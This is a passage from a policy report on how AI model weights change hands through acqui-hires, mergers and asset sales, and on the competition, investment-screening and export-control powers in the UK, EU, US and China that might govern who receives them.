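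It considered that a team with its know-how could be an enterprise even without other assets. The licence strengthened the case, but the conclusion did not depend on the computing clusters. The fact that each employee had signed a separate contract did not change the conclusion. Microsoft had obtained the waiver before making the offers, and the two companies had agreed on steps to keep the team together. A company recruiting on the open market does not normally sign an agreement with the previous employer first.

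The CMA's reasoning is persuasive about competition, but it treats the weights as the less important part of the deal. That is right for a buyer who wants to build the next leading chatbot, but not for one who wants to misuse an existing model. If a buyer had taken only a copy of the weights, the CMA might well have classed them as bare assets and had no power to review the deal.

### How the CMA got jurisdiction, and why it cleared the deal

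Besides finding an enterprise, the CMA had to show either that Inflection had enough UK revenue, which it did not, or that the merged businesses supplied at least 25% of some product in the UK and the deal had increased their share.

For this test, the CMA used visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Pi and Copilot each had between 0 and 5% of the visits, but the CMA also counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which brought the combined share to between 60 and 70%. Microsoft objected that the data left out mobile apps, and that the employees it had hired did not own a chatbot and so brought no market share with them. The CMA accepted that the data had limits but thought it was good enough for this test.

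Without ChatGPT, Microsoft and Inflection would have had at most 10% of the visits, far below the threshold. A buyer with no chatbot would not have met the test either, because it would have had no share for Pi to increase. The test therefore catches large, well-known AI companies but misses newcomers the authorities know nothing about. If the concern is who holds the weights, it would make more sense for the test to catch the newcomers instead.

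The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, seven weeks after opening its formal inquiry, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It found that Inflection was too weak for its loss to harm competition. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the data, well behind the ninth, and was not gaining share while many rivals were growing. Inflection was proud of Pi's emotional intelligence, but competitors either knew little about it or thought they could offer something similar. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection as a competitor. Inflection's plan to sell to businesses was at an early stage, and the potential customers the CMA contacted did not think the product stood out.

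All this is good evidence about competition, but a model's market share is a poor guide to what someone could do with its weights. The CMA itself noted that Pi was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. A competition regulator could easily clear the sale of a laboratory that had a very capable model but almost no customers.

In its published decision, the CMA does not discuss how many copies of the weights existed, how well either company protected them, or whether anyone should delete any. It mentions safety only as a feature on which chatbots compete, along with price and speed. The redacted passages may contain more, but that seems unlikely, because the CMA's legal duty is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Parliament had not asked it to examine these issues, so it would be unfair to blame it for leaving them out.

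In a 2025 review, the law firm Weil counts five UK investigations into partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. The CMA found that it had jurisdiction only in the Inflection case. Weil expected the CMA to keep treating some acqui-hires as mergers, because the reforms then under discussion mostly concerned other tests. But one of those other tests was the 25% test, and the CMA could not have reviewed the Inflection deal without it.

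### Germany and the European Union

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also decided that the deal amounted to a merger. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) calls the hiring of Inflection's staff, together with the rights to its key intellectual property, a "de facto takeover". Until recently, the authority had not thought it could use merger law against direct hiring, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025).

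German law allows the authority to review the purchase of a company with little revenue if the price is above €400 million and the company has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft had paid more than €400 million, but Pi had too few German users, so the authority dropped the case in November 2024. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that in future it could review such deals and prohibit them if necessary.

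The number of local users is a reasonable test for a competition authority, which protects local customers. It would make little sense as a test for dangerous weights, because a stolen or carelessly stored model can harm people in a country where nobody used the chatbot.

The European Commission made even less progress in reviewing the deal, though seven member states had asked it to do so under a rule that lets countries refer mergers to it. The Commission thought Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for models and chatbots, according to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024). It regarded the agreements as a "structural change in the market" that amounted to a merger, as quoted in The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024).

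But on 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL that countries cannot refer a merger they have no power to review themselves. All seven withdrew their requests. The European Commission (2024) announced the withdrawals on 18 September, a day before its deadline, and took no decision.

The British, German and EU authorities agreed that Microsoft had in effect taken over at least part of Inflection's business, but none of them stopped it. Their published reasons concern market position, revenue and users. None set conditions on the weights, and the German and EU authorities never reached the stage where they could have.

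### The American inquiry

In the United States, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing a merger above a certain size. The threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Companies that make licence-and-hire deals generally hold that they have not merged and do not have to file.

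In June 2024 a person familiar with the matter said the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had designed the Inflection deal to avoid a merger review, according to ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles*. A *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by the blogger Siegler adds that the FTC had sent both companies civil subpoenas for documents going back about two years. The article also says that if the FTC found that Microsoft should have reported the deal, it could ask a court to fine Microsoft and suspend the deal during a full investigation.

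Microsoft responded much as it had in Britain, telling GeekWire that the agreements gave it "the opportunity to recruit individuals" while letting Inflection pursue its independent business. It also said it was confident it had met its reporting duties. The FTC reportedly asked Amazon about its deal with Adept that summer, and in 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was looking into Google's deal with Character.AI.

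More than two years later, the FTC does not appear to have announced any result of its inquiry into the Inflection deal. It has not publicly accused Microsoft of breaking the filing rules or said that it has closed the matter. In January 2026, The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that regulators had not yet unwound any deal of this kind. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that a wider FTC investigation into Microsoft's cloud and AI business was still active the following month, but that investigation concerns whether Microsoft illegally monopolised business software markets.

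In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on television that the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, Bloomberg reported in *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In February, Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to scrutinise newer deals by Meta, Google and Nvidia, and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. The senators said they were worried that such deals would push up prices and choke off innovation, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

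By June the FTC was still studying the problem. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that it had become better at finding out about acqui-hires before they closed, and that it was examining whether its existing powers were enough. The FTC had also asked the public whether the merger filing form should capture more of these deals. He thought companies no longer had a reason to avoid the normal process, because the FTC would not delay a legal deal.

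Earlier notice could also help protect model weights, because a government that learns of a deal in advance can ask who will receive the files before anyone sends them. But the questions Ferguson described are about whether an arrangement resembles a merger, so FTC staff would need another reason to ask about security.

Ferguson acknowledged that acting after the deal has closed is much harder. A court could cancel a licence, but it could hardly order 70 people to go back to their old jobs, and it would struggle to verify that the buyer had erased the weights.

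## Company sales and splits in 2025 and 2026

Large technology companies kept making licence-and-hire deals after 2024. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counted at least six between early 2024 and the second half of 2025. But AI companies began to change hands in more varied ways. In July 2025 Google and a smaller company, Cognition, split the coding company Windsurf within four days. In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Meta bought the whole of Manus, which makes AI agents, and then had to give it up when the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale. China was attempting to reverse an AI deal after it had closed, which Ferguson of the FTC considered very difficult.

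### Windsurf, July 2025

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, made an AI assistant for programmers and had about 250 employees. Its customers could choose among models from several labs. In May 2025, the company added its own first family of models, SWE-1. The same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf failed partly because Microsoft's licence from OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's intellectual property too, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Microsoft sells a competing assistant, GitHub Copilot. When a laboratory that has granted a broad licence buys another company, the licence holder may therefore get that company's models without taking part in the sale.

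Google made its deal with Windsurf after OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with the company expired, Fortune (2025) reported. On 11 July 2025, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff for Google DeepMind. It paid about $2.4 billion for the people and a licence and took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). The licence is non-exclusive and covers only some of Windsurf's technology, VentureBeat reported.

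Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had its first call with Windsurf after 5 p.m. that same Friday, and the two had signed an agreement by Monday. Cognition bought the intellectual property, product, brand and business for an undisclosed price. Most of the staff reportedly kept their jobs (SiliconANGLE, *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf*, 2025).

Before that week, Windsurf held the weights of its own models, as did any cloud company that ran them. Cognition took over Windsurf's copy. Google may also have one, but neither side has said whether the licensed technology includes weight files. Google already had much stronger models than SWE-1, so it probably wanted the engineers and the right to reuse their ideas more than the weights. If a laboratory with a frontier model broke up in the same way, two companies could have working copies within days.

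No public body appears to have reviewed either buyer before the deals, and there would have been little time to do so. By comparison, the CMA's formal inquiry into the Inflection deal took seven weeks. The companies also do not seem to have announced any safety conditions.

Anthropic, by contrast, had power over how Windsurf used its Claude models. Earlier in 2025 the two companies fell out and Windsurf's customers lost access to Claude. Windsurf's new chief executive, Jeff Wang, said "we're friends with Anthropic again" when he announced the sale to Cognition, VentureBeat reported. A laboratory that sells access and keeps the weights can cut off a customer whose new owner it distrusts. If Anthropic had delivered the weights, it would have had to go to court to stop Windsurf from using them.

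### xAI inside SpaceX

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI, which Musk also controlled. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026).

The merger gave the weights a new parent company but left them under Musk's control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes the merger as "between entities under common control". Some of Musk's shares carry ten votes each, and holders of that class elect a majority of the board. Investors who buy ordinary shares therefore cannot outvote him on who runs the laboratory.

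xAI held the Grok weights before the merger and presumably still does, as part of SpaceX. Other copies already existed, because xAI had published the weights of some older Grok models. SpaceX also relies on outside cloud companies for part of its AI computing, so newer weights may sit on machines that it doesn't own. More employees could gain access as the businesses combine. SpaceX told investors that changes to "infrastructure-sharing arrangements" and "organizational restructurings" were continuing in its AI work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

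SpaceX warns investors that hackers could compromise its valuable property, including model weights and source code. It gives no assurance that its security programme will detect or contain an attack, and it would have to cover the losses from its own funds. Lawyers write these warnings to cover every possible misfortune, so they are not evidence that SpaceX guards Grok badly, and they don't help an outsider guess which of RAND's five security levels it meets.

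SpaceX, the new parent, might even improve the security of Grok's weights. It handles classified information and must meet the US Defense Department's cybersecurity standards to win some contracts. But those standards exist to protect the government's information, and SpaceX mentions them when discussing its satellite services. It may or may not guard Grok's weights to a similar standard.

SpaceX also took on xAI's legal duties. Its prospectus lists the EU's AI Act and new AI laws in California and New York among the rules that could raise its costs, delay new systems or force it to change or drop features. Those features include "less constrained modes", such as Grok's "Unhinged" voice. A prospectus is meant to warn investors about costs, so it's not surprising that it lists safety laws as a business risk. Neither company appears to have made a new promise about safety or custody of the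 weights as part of the merger.

Several regulators were already investigating Grok. In the month of the merger, the Irish Data Protection Commission opened a large inquiry into how Grok processes Europeans' personal data, including children's. The FTC is asking xAI and other companies how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. These inquiries deal with what Grok produces and what data it uses, and would not normally examine who can copy the model.

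It is unclear if any public body considered whether SpaceX was a suitable holder of the weights. A merger authority might well have found nothing to consider, since Musk controlled them before and after the deal. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US stock markets, reviews companies' disclosures to investors but does not approve the business. SOC Investment Group, an investor organisation, complained in a letter that SpaceX had left out information about xAI. Bloomberg quotes a passage from the letter about testing xAI's assets for a loss of value.

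Debt could one day force a sale of the Grok weights. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described the xAI group as "saddled with billions of dollars in debt" and short of revenue. SpaceX as a whole owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026. The merger probably made xAI's creditors less likely to force an early sale, because SpaceX has other sources of revenue. But trouble with rockets or satellites could now affect who ends up with the weights. Creditors' claims would depend partly on whether the group had pledged the weights as security for its loans.

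### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its founders started the company in Wuhan and Beijing. In the summer of 2025 they moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its operations in China, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny. Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025. It paid more than $2 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2025).

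Meta got few, if any, model weights when it bought Manus. Manus had built a framework around existing Western language models instead of developing its own, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026). Meta got Manus's staff, its customers and their data, and the software that directs those models. The laboratories that had trained the models kept the weights, whoever owned Manus. If Manus had adapted open-weight models for its own use, Meta would have received those weights.

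Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, promised users that the company would join Meta "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made". The founders of DeepMind had sought similar promises of independence from Google. Xiao's promise did not cover safety or the handling of models.

The Chinese government began examining the deal almost immediately. In March 2026 it barred Xiao and another co-founder, Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, announced that its office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the whole decision in one sentence.

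O'Melveny calls this the first time China ordered a completed deal undone under its 2021 rules on foreign investment. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls it "likely" the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector. The decision refers to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. O'Melveny thinks the NDRC chose that word to reach the Chinese business behind a company based in Singapore.

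The NDRC gave no reasons, but it was apparently worried about the transfer of advanced technology, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). China also had export controls and rules on sending data abroad, but O'Melveny points out that neither would have let it reverse a change of ownership. Using its investment rules got the government a quick result and left Meta very little to contest, whereas a competition inquiry would have taken longer and required evidence and published reasons.

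### What Meta could give back

The published order did not explain how to undo the purchase, but reports based on anonymous sources give some details. Beijing gave Meta several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. Meta also had to delete from its own systems any data and technology it had received, or risk penalties, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. It was unclear what counted as a Chinese asset, since Manus had moved to Singapore months before the sale.

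Ownership was relatively easy to reverse, even though Manus's earlier investors had already received their money. In August three of them, Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Meta therefore appears to have recovered roughly what it paid.

Meta could also cut off access. At the start of June it barred Manus staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). An internal memo told employees to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems. Quartz (2026) reported that some connections still worked, including those to Instagram and Meta's advertising software.

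Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that on 23 and 24 August it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought the company. Those users could save a copy beforehand and load it back from 25 August, so much of the data could return to Manus within days. The company said only that rules in particular jurisdictions required the deletion, and that it stored its data in the United States and Singapore. The announcement does not mention code or models.

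Code is harder to return because Meta had built Manus's technology into its own systems. Blocking access stops new copying but doesn't remove what Meta's engineers copied or rewrote during the previous five months. Work done with Manus may also have survived in the projects that employees transferred. As of June, Meta had not explained how it would prove to the NDRC that the technology was gone. Meta would face the same difficulty as a seller of weights who promises to delete every copy, and fragments of code are harder to find than weight files.

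When Meta's deal with Manus collapsed, Meta's engineers still knew what they had learned from Manus, but Manus's staff could go back to working for the company. Manus resumed independent operations under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). By October it was rejoining the competition among AI agent companies in China, as Yu (2026) reported in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*.

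Unlike the regulators in the Inflection case, the NDRC stopped a buyer. But it published no assessment of Meta's security or of what Meta might do with the technology, and it seems to have objected to foreign ownership. There is also no sign of a public review of how safely the new owners would hold the technology. In June Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). That would have brought the company more firmly under Chinese law, but would not in itself have protected its technology against theft or misuse.

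### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Three days before the Manus decision, the Canadian company Cohere, which trains its own language models, announced plans to combine with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha also used to train its own models, but it had already stopped competing to build large ones and parted ways with its founder, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. The article puts the combined company's value at around $20 billion.

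The companies presented the deal as a way for governments and businesses to control their own technology, an aim usually called sovereign AI. Fortune (2026) describes the deal as part of several countries' effort to find alternatives to American and Chinese systems. Schwarz Group, a German retailer that already owned a large part of Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million in financing, according to the joint announcement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (Schwarz Digits, 2026).

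Public accounts of the deal focus more on customers than on models. Many of Aleph Alpha's customers are public bodies in the European Union, and the company cited those relationships as a major reason for the merger, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Aleph Alpha's technology includes HAL, a design that helps models process unfamiliar text, and tools for checking whether a model works as expected. Cohere could use both without Aleph Alpha's old weights, which are probably worth little by now.

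Aleph Alpha held those weights before the deal, and Cohere would control them afterwards. The combined company plans to use STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service, so Schwarz could gain physical custody of newer models while also being a major investor. The company also plans to offer customised AI to heavily regulated organisations. Each customer that runs the models on its own machines will need a copy, so Cohere will depend on its customers' security as well as its own. But a government with its own copy could keep using the model if Cohere later failed or was sold.

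The plan needed approval from shareholders and regulators, according to the technology blog Underside. It is unclear whether the companies have received it and completed the merger. The German and Canadian governments supported the deal, but their support for a domestic alternative does not show how well the new owner protects its models. The companies promised customers control over their technology and data, but do not appear to have made any specific promise about guarding the weights.

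In June 2026, within a year of Windsurf's break-up, SpaceX agreed to buy another AI developer, Cursor, in exchange for shares, according to a Caixin headline. Cursor makes a coding tool that is one of Windsurf's main rivals.

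## Government powers over who may receive model weights

China could order Meta to give up Manus because Meta was a foreign buyer. Most government powers to refuse a buyer also apply to foreign buyers, since legislatures wrote them to keep useful technology away from rival states. These powers have little to do with whether a buyer could keep a dangerous model secure.

A government power is most useful against unvetted owners if it covers weights sold without the company that made them, covers licences as well as purchases, applies to domestic buyers, and still applies when the seller is bankrupt. The UK has a law that does all of this, at least on paper, but the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are based, has no such law.

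### CFIUS and foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block a deal or order a foreign owner to sell.

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended this power to some smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Manatt's *CFIUS Considerations for Foreign Lenders in the Wake of COVID-19* lists the investor rights that can bring such an investment under review, including a seat on the board or a say in the release of critical technologies.

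"Critical technologies" mostly means items on export-control lists, and the US removed closed model weights from those lists in November 2026. A foreign investor with a small stake in a laboratory and a say in whether it releases its models may therefore not face review on that ground, though the laboratory's user data could still make the investment subject to review.

CFIUS can clearly review a foreign purchase of a whole laboratory. It can also review a purchase of assets that amount to a business, such as weights sold with staff, customers and contracts. Weights sold on their own are harder to fit into the rules. The CMA might similarly have treated them as bare assets under UK merger law. A non-exclusive licence is harder still to fit, because the owner keeps the business. An early draft of the 2018 law would have let CFIUS review some deals in which a US company supplied a foreign partner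 with intellectual property and technical support, but Congress dropped that provision and left such transfers to export controls.

Bankruptcy does not exempt a deal from CFIUS review. King & Spalding's *CFIUS Bankruptcy Foreclosures and Debt Restructuring* reports that CFIUS regularly reviewed bankruptcy sales before 2018, including the sale of the battery maker A123, but that some in the market thought bankruptcy was a loophole. Under the 2018 reform, the rules state that a covered deal remains covered when it arises from "a bankruptcy proceeding or other form of default on debt", according to the text published by FindLaw. A foreign lender that could gain control of a US laboratory after a default may therefore also need clearance.

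CFIUS is also fairly likely to notice a bankruptcy sale. According to the American College of Bankruptcy, the Treasury has a team dedicated to searching press releases, databases and bankruptcy filings for unreported deals. The team would find much less evidence of a private licence.

CFIUS cannot review purchases by American buyers unless they are acting for someone abroad, even if the buyer acquires a dangerous model and stores it badly. The rules give the example of a foreign company that secretly gives money to a US citizen, who then buys all the shares in a US business on its behalf. CFIUS can review that purchase if it finds out about the arrangement.

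### The British law and the Manchester licence

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers assets as well as companies. It defines assets to include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, and lists trade secrets, algorithms and software as examples. Model weights easily fit this definition. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a buyer gains control of an asset if it acquires the right to use it to a greater extent than before. A licence can therefore give a buyer control even though the owner keeps the asset.

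The government used this power against a university in 2022. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 technology, camera chips that process images on the sensor itself, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could then have used it to develop, make and sell products. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) blocked the deal because the technology had both civilian and military uses and the risk would arise when the intellectual property reached the company.

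The deal was the first the government blocked under the Act, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). In January 2023 the government allowed the university to share the technology in certain circumstances if a minister agreed, but it kept the ban on the licence, according to the department's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023).

The same reasoning could apply to a licence for model weights. In principle, it could even have applied to Microsoft's deal with Inflection, because the 2021 Act covers assets abroad if someone uses them to supply people in the UK, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had British users. The CMA could examine only the deal's effect on competition, whereas a minister using the Act could have asked where the weights were going.

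But the government may not hear about such a deal in time, because nobody has to notify it of a purchase or licence of assets alone. The Manchester parties did so voluntarily. A buyer does have to notify the government before taking over certain companies in 17 sensitive parts of the economy, including AI. If a deal needs approval and goes ahead without it, the deal is void and the buyer may face civil or criminal penalties, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Implications of the National Security and Investment Act 2021 for office holders*.

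A minister can call in an asset deal for review after it closes, generally for up to five years. By then the buyer may have copied the weights. If the minister ordered the buyer to return them, verifying that it had kept no copies would be as hard as verifying any promise to delete them.

The UK government also plans to narrow the AI category for compulsory notification. According to its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the category will cover companies that create or modify AI systems and exclude most that only use them. This will spare ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork. The change may also allow a company that bought a frontier model and ran it unchanged to be sold without compulsory notification, depending on how the final regulations treat holders of weights.

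The Act also covers British buyers, so a minister could refuse a domestic buyer with no record. The minister would need to find a risk to national security, and poor security around a model that can break into company networks would be a reasonable basis for that finding. The Act generally excludes assets that a person acquires mainly for purposes outside their trade or business, which leaves an odd gap for private individuals.

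The British government cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Most of those deals presumably carried little risk, so the figure is a poor guide to how it would treat the sale of a frontier model. A minister could call in the sale of an American laboratory with British customers for review, but would struggle to enforce an order against a buyer who kept the weights in the United States.

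### British insolvency officials

When a British company fails, an outsider takes charge of its property. An administrator tries to rescue the company or sell it as a going concern, a liquidator winds it up, and a receiver usually sells property for a lender. Any of them might briefly control the company's model weights before a buyer does.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 exempts administrators from notification. But government guidance in July 2022 confirmed that appointing a liquidator, receiver or trustee in bankruptcy could count as an acquisition and require prior approval. A failing laboratory could therefore have to wait for a minister's approval before anyone had authority to pay for its servers or change its passwords.

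The government later promised to fix part of this. TLT's *Making the UK's National Security and Investment (NSI) regime "more business friendly"* describes a planned exemption for liquidators, official receivers and special administrators, expected in autumn 2024. TLT's list leaves out receivers whom lenders appoint privately. Mondaq's *Proposed mini reforms to the National Security and Investment Act 2021* reports that the government again announced reforms covering insolvency practitioners in July 2025, so the exemption had evidently not taken effect by then. It is unclear whether it is now in force.

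Once an official or lender has taken control, a sale to a third party is still subject to compulsory or voluntary notification, according to Latham & Watkins' *National Security and Investment Act cold comfort for officeholders* (2022). It therefore makes sense to let the official take control quickly and spend more time examining the buyer.

### The control on weights that nobody enforced

Export controls apply to the movement of an item, regardless of the contract. If a control covers a model's weights, sending them abroad can require a government licence whether the recipient bought them, licensed them or received them free, and this remains true in a bankruptcy.

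In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open-weight models, to its control list. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, required a licence to send them to any destination, with exceptions for recipients that posed less risk. Its strategy also included security conditions for places abroad where companies stored advanced models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). The framework came unusually close to a test of how well the next holder would protect the weights.

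Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS confirms in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that nobody ever enforced it.

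The November rule concentrates on computing power instead. It requires licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Holding Kimi K3 takes only about 70 chips. The rule may make it harder to train a rival model, but someone who already has the weights of a similar model could run several copies without reaching the threshold.

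### Eighteen days in June 2026

The Commerce Department had abandoned its control on model weights, but it soon found another way to restrict models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The company would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

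Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the workaround made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said the workaround exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find.

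On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter listed the exempt organisations. Lutnick dropped the remaining restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

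The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Officials had often sent such letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but a ban on all foreign access to a product was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the action had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

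Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation does not easily justify a ban on Canadians, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The court may never rule on the main question, because the restrictions ended a week later.

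Much of the legal dispute is about whether access counts as an export, since someone who chats with Fable never receives the model. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and businesses still rely on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling a chatbot's reply a release of the model is a considerable stretch.

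### Could the same power stop a sale?

The government would have a much stronger case for using export controls against a sale of weights to a foreign buyer than it had in June. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and *Harvard Law Review* agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. The department could forbid delivery without a licence by sending a letter to the laboratory or to whoever was running its bankruptcy. The June letter took effect as soon as it arrived, so the government could probably act before most buyers could complete a purchase.

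Even this case is open to dispute, because the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter never identified that item. A buyer could also argue that weights resemble compiled software, since the regulations do not control the release of compiled software to foreigners inside the United States. These arguments would probably take longer to settle than the sale.

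The June letter did not cover sales from one American company to another. It covered exports, re-exports and "transfers (in-country)", but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines the last of these as a change of use or user "within the same foreign country". A laboratory in San Francisco could therefore hand its weights to an unknown company in Nevada without exporting anything.

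Export controls could still restrict what the domestic buyer did with the weights. If a control covered them, the buyer would need a licence to give them to a foreign employee without permanent residence or send them to a server abroad. But the June letter was addressed to Anthropic, so the department would have to find the new owner and send it a separate letter.

The definition of a foreign person also leaves a gap that a front company could use. It covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents and, as *Harvard Law Review* describes it, entities not incorporated in the United States. If a foreign owner set up a company in Delaware, delivering the weights to its American staff would not obviously be an export. CFIUS looks at who controls the buyer, so it could review the deal if the same company bought the whole laboratory. If the company bought only a copy of the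 files, the purchase might escape both export controls and CFIUS review.

A domestic buyer might also publish the weights, and the regulations generally exempt software that is already widely available. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after publication, export controls work only "at the right chokepoints".

Sanctions law does not fill the gap. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can freeze property or forbid dealings only if the property involves a foreign interest, so sanctions would stop a sale to a sanctioned Russian company but not to a careless American one. *Harvard Law Review* adds that the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers.

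The government has more informal influence over laboratories than these rules suggest. On the day Lutnick partly relented, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. An order signed on 2 June had set up an officially voluntary arrangement for releasing frontier models, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

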